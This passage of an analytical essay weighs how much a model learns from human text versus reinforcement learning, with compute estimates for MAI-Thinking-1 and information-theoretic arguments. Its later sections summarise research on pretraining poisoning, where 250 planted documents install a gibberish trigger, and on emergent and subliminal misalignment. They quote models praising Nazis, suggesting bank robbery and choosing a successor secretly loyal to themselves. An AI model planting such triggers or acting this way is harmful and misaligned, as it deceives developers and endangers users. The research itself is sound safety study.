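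Microsoft AI found it important to balance the mix by samples and reports that the lopsided token counts did not harm helpfulness or safety. This is some evidence that sample count is the better guide to influence here. The evidence would be stronger if the company had published a comparison between mixes, or if the next stage had not been more RL on helpfulness and safety.

### Compute, with the missing numbers filled in

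The published figures are enough to calculate the compute used for base training. At 6N FLOP per token, it was 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For RL, Microsoft AI says its runs lasted thousands of steps and gives limits on the size of each step, but it doesn't give totals for steps, tokens or FLOP. The RL figures below are therefore estimates based on those limits and some assumptions.

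Each RL step used at most 12,000 responses. If the average response was 30,000 tokens long and all the RL runs together took 3,000 steps, the model would have trained on 1.08 trillion RL tokens. At 8N FLOP per token for generation and training together, RL would have taken 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4% of the base model's compute. RL would have needed about 70,000 such steps to match the base model's compute.

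Thirty thousand tokens is a guess. The developer limited responses to 8,000 tokens at the start of RL and raised the limit in stages to 128,000. Another published limit gives a high estimate. The developer packed short responses end to end into 7,040 sequences per step. If each sequence held up to 128,000 tokens, a full step would have had about 900 million tokens, or 75,000 for each of the 12,000 responses. Ten thousand steps of that size would bring RL to 36% of the base model's FLOP. This is probably too high, since the early steps can't have been nearly that large.

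Neither estimate includes the attempts that the developer threw away. These took fairly little compute because the developer's screening could drop a problem after 16 attempts. Suppose it dropped nine out of ten problems at that point. The model would have made 9 × 16 + 16 + 128 = 288 attempts for every 128 it trained on. If all attempts were the same length, RL compute would rise by about 31%, which would raise the low estimate from 4% to just under 6%.

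RL's share is much larger when measured in chip-time. Microsoft trained the base model on 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 chips, each running at about 20% of its peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. (The short last phase of mid-training used half as many chips.) At that rate, base training takes about 20 days on the full cluster.

Microsoft AI reports that pretraining lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns and that the other 90% of the time was productive, which implies about 19 productive days. The formula gives a similar figure, just under 18 days for pretraining alone. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The 6N rule leaves out attention, which would add roughly 8% on the published design.

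The largest RL job ran on 4,864 GB300 chips, a newer type. Of these, 4,096 generated rollouts and the other 768 calculated gradients and updated the parameters. The job would have had to run for about 33 days to use as many chip-days as base training did, but Microsoft doesn't say how long it ran.

This split explains why chip-time and FLOP give such different results. In the low estimate, the 768 chips would take about a week to process the 1.08 trillion tokens, assuming the newer chips work at the same effective speed as the older ones. All 4,864 chips would be occupied for that week. That is about 20% of the chip-days in base training but only 4% of the FLOP. If no rollouts were discarded, each generating chip would do about a sixteenth as many FLOP as each training chip.

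The table gives the human share under both estimates, counting all of base training as human and none of RL. It leaves out discarded rollouts and the fine-tuning stages.

| Rule | 3,000 steps of 30,000-token responses | 10,000 steps of 75,000-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in pretraining and mid-training | About 100% | About 100% |
| Optimizer steps | 99% | 96% |
| All trained tokens | 97% | 79% |
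| FLOP | 96% | 74% |
| Chip-time | 83% | 37% |

Base training took about 250,000 steps of 134 million tokens each, so RL makes little difference to the step count under either estimate. Measured in FLOP, base training takes most of the compute in both columns, unlike in Cursor's Composer 2.5, which started from another company's base model. Measured in chip-time, RL could take anywhere from a sixth of the total to well over half. Microsoft could narrow this range a great deal by publishing just the number of RL steps and the average response length.

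The fine-tuning stages would barely change any of these figures. A million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each come to 30 billion tokens, and training on them once takes about 0.1% of the base model's FLOP. Yet most of what the specialists learned reached the released model through this training.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Microsoft AI reports final scores of 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It shows earlier RL scores only as rising curves. It also publishes samples of the model's reasoning from weaker and stronger stages of RL, which give a better idea of what changed.

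The answer to one AIME problem is the sum of the three values of k for which a certain function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker model guesses that these points are numbers from the problem, invents values of k to fit, and answers 704. The stronger model derives four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checks each, rejects 512 because one of its two points would be negative, and correctly answers 240. On another problem, the stronger model expresses doubt about an argument it has just made and tests it on a one-square grid.

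In a coding task, the weaker model lists its changes, compares them with the requirements and declares the work finished. The stronger model runs the project's tests first. Microsoft AI reports that the habit of running tests emerged during RL. The invented model had much the same habit, so at least that part of the example was realistic.

The curves and samples don't isolate the effect of RL, so they don't justify crediting these changes to RL and everything that was there before to human text. Other parts of the training setup also changed during RL. The developer moved the science and math specialist to newer base models partway through, so some of the rise in its scores may come from better pretraining. The developer also let the model write longer responses as RL went on, and length alone can raise a score. With no further training, the finished model's AIME score rises from 95.0% to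 97.0% when it may write 256,000 tokens instead of 128,000.

The developer also chose the samples to illustrate a contrast. The samples don't show how often the model ran tests before or after RL, so one can't calculate even the difference between the two rates.

Even with the rates, the difference would not separate human from machine influence, because the model had already trained on trillions of tokens of people's code and then learned to run tests using projects and tests that people had written.

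Readable reasoning is similarly hard to credit. Byrnes attributes it to imitation. During this model's RL, however, words from other languages began to appear in the reasoning as responses got longer, and these episodes went along with instability in training. The developer added a term to the reward for staying in English:

language reward = max(1 − 0.005 × number of non-English words, 0)

The total reward included half of this term, so 40 foreign words lowered the reward by 0.1, compared with a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model could write readable English because it had learned from people, but Microsoft evidently didn't trust this ability to last through RL. Microsoft also found that preventing the model from choosing very improbable words worked about as well as this term, which suggests that many of the foreign words were accidents of sampling rather than the start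 of a private language.

The report's closest thing to a removal test is a comparison of two mixes of pretraining text. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the proportions of the sources so that one mix favored science and the other code. Two repetitive science sources made up 11.8% of the first mix and 0.3% of the second. The science-heavy model was better at predicting unseen scientific text early in training, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft AI suspects that the two sources helped smaller models a good deal but were too repetitive to be much use to larger ones. The model trained on more scientific text therefore ended up worse at predicting it, a result one could not have foreseen by counting tokens.

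A small set of examples can also have a large effect. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on a test of counting and copying in long documents, compared with 95% for the best models. Microsoft then trained a much smaller model from the same family on 1,000 synthetic examples of the task, and it scored over 90%. The company took this as a sign that the test is easy to overfit and stopped prioritizing it.

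## How much a model learns from each unit of compute

When a developer adds up training compute, a FLOP of RL counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. But Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, estimates that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If he is right, a developer could put half its compute into RL and still have a model that learned almost everything from people's writing.

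### One bit per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, picking the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from each token. A model that knows how common each token is has only about 11 bits per token left to learn, and one that can also use the context has a few. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

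In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets any feedback, and then it learns only whether it passed. The average information in that result depends on the pass rate p, the fraction of attempts that succeed:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, success and failure each carry 1 bit of information, which is the highest average a pass-or-fail reward can give. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and a failure carries 0.014 bits because the model nearly always fails. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. It is the same at 99%, where the model nearly always succeeds. Microsoft required pass rates of 10% to 80% for MAI-Thinking-1's problems, which correspond to between 0.47 and 1 bit per attempt.

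The gap between pretraining and RL therefore grows with the length of the rollout. With 1,000 tokens per rollout, pretraining provides up to 3,000 times as much information per token as RL. With 10,000 tokens, it provides up to 30,000 times as much. Ord guesses that a rollout has about a million output tokens for agentic tasks that take a person an hour or two, which would raise the factor to as much as 3 million.

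Suppose a developer pretrains a model with N parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then trains it on 10 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each:

| | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Most the model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 60N trillion | 30 trillion bits |
| RL | 0.1 trillion | 0.8N trillion | 10 million bits |
| RL's share | 1% | 1.3% | 0.00003% |

One might object that each RL update changes billions of parameters, which looks like far more than one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the RL researcher John Schulman, has a proof that answers this. The update from one rollout is the product of two things:

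update = ∇ log p(rollout) × advantage

Anyone with the model and the rollout could calculate the gradient without knowing what the task rewards. Only the advantage, a single number, depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than that number does, however many parameters it changes.

The estimate for pretraining is less certain. Ord checks it against GPT-4, assuming about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits of storage, and 10 trillion tokens of training data. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. But Schulman cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, not 30, which would reduce the figure to 0.2 bits per token. He also puts the typical loss on language-model data at about 1 bit per token, and some of that is unlearnable, such as the phone number in an advertisement. These corrections shrink Ord's factor by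 3 to 15 times, but on long rollouts RL still learns thousands of times less than pretraining per unit of compute.

### The number of possible answers

Bits per FLOP equal samples per FLOP multiplied by bits per sample. Long rollouts give RL fewer samples per FLOP, and a weak model also gets fewer bits from each sample. Suppose the answer is a single token and an untrained model picks from 100,000 tokens at random. In supervised learning, the model sees the right token, which is worth 16.6 bits. In RL, it learns only whether its guess was right, which is worth about 0.0002 bits on average because the guess is almost always wrong. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same compute, a model would spend most of its training at pass rates where it learns almost nothing from RL.

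Seeing the correct answer always gives a model at least as much information as learning whether its own guess was correct. This comparison therefore can't be extended by setting −log₂ p, the surprise of seeing the right answer, against H(p). By that formula, RL would overtake supervised learning once the pass rate exceeds 50%.

The formula is wrong because it leaves out the number of possible answers. If there are only two, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so seeing the right answer and having a guess graded give the same information. If there are three, and the model assigns them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, seeing the right answer gives 1.5 bits on average, while grading a guess drawn from the same probabilities, as in RL, gives about 0.91. RL never gives more information than seeing the right answer, and the gap widens as the number of plausible answers grows.

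The assumption about compute is also doubtful, though here the error makes RL look less informative than it is. For a model that already does well, each tenfold fall in the error rate may take about the same compute. Going from 90% to 99% correct would then take as much compute as going from zero to 90%, and the model would spend much more of its training at pass rates where a rollout is informative.

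*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the outcome earns a reward, any post-training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded attempts to improve much on the base model. Real tasks may be easier, but the risk of needing so many attempts is one reason developers work so hard on mid-training before they start RL.

### Bits about the task

The best reply to Ord is that his count is right, but some bits are more useful than others. Suppose a programmer posts a fix for a bug on a forum. To predict the post, a model must learn something about the greeting, the typos, the version number and the programmer's opinion of the software, as well as the fix. Only a few of those bits help it repair bugs, whereas a reward for passing the tests is entirely about repairing bugs. Ord concedes part of this. He says that success or failure is nearly always relevant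 to a task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment has little value.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains how RL separates useful information from the rest. If the model attempts a problem k times, the rollouts contain a lot of text but at most k × H(p) bits of information relevant to the task. Features that help a rollout succeed correlate with the reward, so their effect on the parameters builds up over many attempts. The effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel because those features appear in both successes and failures. Supervised fine-tuning has no such filter, so the model has to learn the irrelevant wording along with the method.

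RL can improve a pretrained language model greatly in a few hundred steps, while RL from random parameters is notoriously slow. This may be because the pretrained model needs only a small adjustment to something it can already do. A network learning an Atari game from scratch has to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret the screen.

However, the reply cancels a factor of 30,000 only if fewer than one in 30,000 pretraining bits bear on what RL teaches. That is believable for a narrow habit, such as testing an argument on the smallest case. It is much harder to believe for programming as a whole, since more than half of the tokens in MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining were code.

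Ord suspects that pretraining and RL differ mainly in breadth. Pretraining on the whole web taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. He expects RL to produce great depth on the tasks developers choose but less improvement on others. If so, a model's coding ability could come mostly from RL, while nearly everything it knows about other subjects would still come from human text.

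### Richer rewards and groups of rollouts

The limit of one bit applies to a pass-or-fail grade at the end of a rollout. If a coding task has 40 tests and the developer rewards each one separately, a rollout could carry up to 40 bits, though usually fewer because one mistake tends to make several tests fail. At the full 40 bits, pretraining's advantage over a 10,000-token rollout would fall from 30,000 times to 750 times. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

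A reward at every step can carry even more information. The RLP method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues scores a model's reasoning at each chosen position in a document by how much it makes the next word more predictable. Schulman also points out that some RL algorithms train the model to predict what it will observe, which could yield many more bits per episode. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setup with generated sequences, a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the base model almost never produces. Such a reward is hard to find for real work.

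Groups of rollouts help less than one might expect. Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times and gives only three different final answers. Either one of the three is right or none is, so the grading can turn out in four ways and reveals at most 2 bits. In general, a group with M different answers carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits, or about 5 bits if all 32 differ. The group as a whole carries more than one bit, but each rollout carries much less than one. (This holds for problems with a single answer. Many different programs can pass the same tests.)

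The information in a worked example depends on how hard it would be for the model to find the solution itself. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a correct solution written by a person provides about 20 bits of information. The model could get roughly the same information from a million graded rollouts. Training on a solution found this way supplies a loss at every token but doesn't add information about the task, because the grader only judged whether the solution was correct.

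### Learning with very few parameters

If RL supplies so few bits, a model should need very little room to store what it learns. Schulman tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

γ is a constant. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer parameters than W. Their shared dimension, the rank, determines how much the addition can store. At rank 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 3 million trainable parameters.

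Schulman compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with training all of a model's parameters, trying a range of learning rates for each. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank LoRAs fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In RL on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full training. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits, or about 50,000 by the stricter count for groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL straight from a base model, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, and Schulman predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results.

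The result fits the bit count but doesn't test it closely, because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits. Morris and colleagues went much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the formula

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of the original matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share the same few numbers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 7,500 grade-school word problems. With 13 trainable parameters, which take up 26 bytes, RL brought its accuracy to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%.

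The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 76% in one place, but a table for another experiment, which takes its baseline from other researchers, gives 88.2%. The gain on these easy problems could therefore be 15 points or only 3. Results from training on harder problems are more convincing. They are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Parameters trained by RL | Average score |
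|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training just thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. The baseline and full-training scores come from other researchers, so small differences between those scores and the thirteen-parameter result may not mean much.

In the word-problem experiment, the model made 90,000 attempts, so by Ord's ceiling the rewards could have carried at most 90,000 bits. The trained parameters could store only 208 bits, less than 1/400 of that, yet RL still improved the model's answers.

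The 13 trained numbers, which take up 208 bits, are useful only in combination with the model's other 7 billion parameters. They probably adjust how the model uses mathematics it already knew. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale, possibly because, as Morris and colleagues suggest, they had seen similar problems in pretraining. Nobody has shown that such a small update could teach a model to work for hours as a software agent.

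### The share of weights that RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides another line of evidence by comparing publicly released models before and after RL. It found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had not changed. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

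The changed parameters were spread across nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only those parameters, the new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and more than 90% of their weights were the same as the originals'. This does not necessarily mean that RL leaves most of a model as training on human text left it.

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But the models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, in which smaller values are closer together. A fixed tolerance can therefore miss real changes in small parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that accounts for this and found that RL had left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged. The lowest figures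 came from a model that had trained for over 3,000 steps on varied tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that RL changes more of the parameters as training continues.

Rounding also hides many changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after it. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size to change its bfloat16 value. For a parameter of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical RL update is about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, so about 13 such updates in the same direction would change the bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of RL.

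| Comparison | Unchanged after RL | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, fixed tolerance (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 68.5% to 96% | 6% to 15% |
| Whole run, tolerance scaled to the parameter (Zhu and colleagues) | 36% to 92% | 0.6% to 18.8% |
| One training step, after rounding (Miahi and Belilovsky) | About 99% | Not measured |

Zhu and colleagues call the sparsity a "superficial artifact", and it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they don't think rounding is the whole explanation. Five RL runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same parameters. In one layer, two runs both changed about 58% of the positions that either changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

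In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) offer a reason for the concentration. They calculate each parameter's Fisher information, Fᵢ, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter would alter the probabilities of the model's own responses. They prove that a parameter's average gradient can't exceed √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal. Most parameters have little effect on which of the likely next words the model picks, so RL tends to change them very little.

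The researchers then picked the 0.1% of parameters with the highest Fisher information before training and froze the rest. Training only those parameters with RL gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% of the parameters gave it almost 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

Zhang and colleagues point out that weight updates show the same sparsity when a model trains on its own responses with a teacher model's feedback on every token, which is far more information than one bit per rollout. So the few bits in a reward may not be why updates are sparse. A single bit can also change every parameter, because it multiplies the whole gradient. The share of weights that change therefore doesn't measure how much a model learned or how much of its behavior comes from people.

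### A human share measured in bits

Ord's estimates could still be used to calculate a human share. The invented model's 9 trillion human tokens provide 27 trillion bits, and its 1 trillion synthetic tokens provide 3 trillion. If its 5 trillion rollout tokens came from 500 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, those rollouts carried at most 500 million bits. The human share is then 90%, compared with 54% when measured by FLOP.

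That is the same as the model's human share of pretraining tokens, and doubling the RL would lower it by less than 0.002 percentage points. The developer would need about 60,000 times as much RL for it to supply half the bits.

This measure would miss some of what MAI-Thinking-1 learned during RL. On the low estimate of 3,000 RL steps with 12,000 responses each, the rewards carried at most 36 million bits, compared with roughly 100 trillion bits from pretraining and mid-training. Yet Microsoft reports that the model's habit of running a project's tests emerged during RL.

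A few bits can matter this much because they can be enough to select among things the model already knows how to do. If a base model could continue a conversation as any of a thousand equally likely characters, choosing one would take about 10 bits but affect every conversation the model had afterward. Memorizing a telephone directory would take millions of bits and hardly affect how the model behaves.

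Factual knowledge is different because the model needs a source for each fact. A model that has never read about the Peace of Westphalia can't learn its date from a pass-or-fail reward unless it happens to guess 1648, and it would need another lucky guess for every other treaty. A human share close to Ord's bit count is therefore reasonable for factual knowledge but not for habits and character, so no single discount on RL compute can be right for both.

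Changes in a model's responses are a better guide to how far RL has moved it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured these with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses:

KL = average of [log p(response before training) − log p(response after training)]

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either RL or supervised fine-tuning. They measured how far the trained model diverged from the original on the new task, averaged over responses that the original model would write. At the same level of success on the new task, RL produced a smaller divergence and the model lost less of its earlier ability. Across both methods, the divergence predicted the loss of earlier ability well, while the size and sparsity of the weight changes did not.

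This supports Ord's practical conclusion that a given amount of RL may leave much of a model intact, though for a different reason. RL keeps the model close to where it started because it trains on responses the model already tends to give. In a small image-recognition experiment, supervised fine-tuning preserved even more of the model than RL did when the researchers chose target answers to minimize divergence from the original model. These were short runs on single tasks, so they don't show how far a model would drift after months of RL on thousands of tasks.

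## When a small share of the data decides behavior

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the parts of a training set do not affect a model's behavior in proportion to their length. Researchers added a tiny amount of text during pretraining, or fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand examples, and the model then behaved quite differently. A percentage of tokens may therefore describe a training set poorly. If a developer calls its pretraining text human-written because only 1% is synthetic, that label could omit text that strongly affects the model's behavior.

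A 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), had already found that a base model could become a usable assistant after fine-tuning on a small set of carefully chosen examples, most of them written by people. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. As *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, such training mainly teaches a model which output formats to use and does little to change how it makes decisions. The newer experiments concern conduct as well as format.

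### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether someone planting documents in a pretraining corpus needs a certain percentage of it or just a certain number of documents. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt.

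About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. In the smallest model, they made up 0.0035% of the tokens, a share more than 20 times as large, but the effect was about the same. The same models wrote normally when the prompt didn't contain the phrase. Each result held across three training runs with different random seeds.

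This is the clearest evidence that a share of tokens can be the wrong measure, because the researchers varied the share while keeping the number of documents fixed. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. However, the planted behavior is very simple, and the largest model is small by 2026 standards. Later training data also matters, since further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a planted behavior in a related test.

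If a model had written all 250 documents, they would have lowered the largest model's human share of tokens by 0.00016 percentage points, which is too small a change to notice in a published percentage.

### One percent of pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when it plays the part of one. This has more to do with a model's character than whether it produces gibberish after an odd phrase. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

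One model trained on this text alone. Two others also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or 1% of the total, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations in one set of documents and badly in the other. For a fourth model, the researchers removed text about AI and replaced it with other web text.

The researchers tested each model on 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them. The table shows how often each model chose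 the misaligned action, the one that served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes.

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model showed little preference either way. Training on the documents about bad behavior moved its score only to 50% on one set of questions and did not change it on the other. The documents about good behavior had a much larger effect. The model had trained on about 2,800 of them for each covered question, so it may partly have been repeating them, but its score fell just as sharply on the textbook questions.

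Filtering changed far more of the text than adding to it did, but had less effect. Removing text about AI meant replacing about 9% of the corpus and lowered misalignment by 14 points on the covered questions, whereas adding 1% lowered it by 36 points.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, fine-tuning them on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and training them on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. Most of the effect survived post-training. The gap between the two models was 25 points, compared with 36 before, although the earlier test used a different prompt.

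The model trained with the bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior can make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If they are right, a small dataset can have opposite effects on a base model and the finished model.

The timing of the documents also mattered. The researchers took an ordinary model after mid-training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about good behavior. These documents made up about 0.1% of all its training text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout pretraining. A token count weights a document the same whether the model trains on it early or late.

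The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The models also chose between two described actions, which is far from acting over many steps with tools. The most important limitation for this dispute is that the post-training included no RL with verifiable rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 1% would still matter after the amounts of RL that developers now use.

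### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that other kinds of bad examples have the same effect. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same areas did not become misaligned.

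OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o's training set, but the 6,000 examples must be a tiny share of it. If each example had 500 tokens, they would total 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the invented model's pretraining text.

The bad examples were, however, 100% of the fine-tuning data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Either the share or the number of bad examples could be responsible, because the total stayed at 6,000 and the two rose together.

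Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that dilution can hide the effect without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-4.1, on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1%.

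The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a string in Python code, a format that resembles the training examples. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code added less than 3 percentage points. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

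In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A measurement of how much this small dataset had changed the model would therefore depend on whether the test mentioned the sea.

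The same problem affects claims that the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's normal scores by fine-tuning it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which would be another case of a tiny dataset deciding behavior. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations, models still misbehaved when prompts resembled the insecure code. Rao and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-14B recover from training on bad financial advice after only 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

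Emergent misalignment itself has replicated well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, the bigger with 397 billion parameters. Alignment scores fell in all four after fine-tuning on insecure code. As a control, the researchers trained a matching version of each model on secure code.

The size of the effect is much less certain. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training prompts but not their content can greatly alter it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), object that fine-tuning only on narrow data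 is an unrealistic substitute for full training, where other data would surround the bad examples. The dilution tests partly answer this objection, but they too used short fine-tuning runs.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

In the experiments described above, a reader of the added text could have guessed roughly what it might do. Cloud and colleagues found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the text doesn't help predict its effect.

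In one experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the fine-tuning. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

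van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open models and tried other preferences. Each student trained on 10,000 lists of up to ten numbers, which is probably less than a million tokens. A control student trained on lists from a teacher with no special instruction. When the teacher had been told to love Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control.

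The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a model from Mistral. Qwen students even became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals.

The lists themselves showed almost no sign of the teacher's love of pandas. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

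Gisler and colleagues got a similar result with paraphrases, which bears directly on the dispute over who should get credit for a rewritten page. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original sentence's meaning. They trained a student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on these paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

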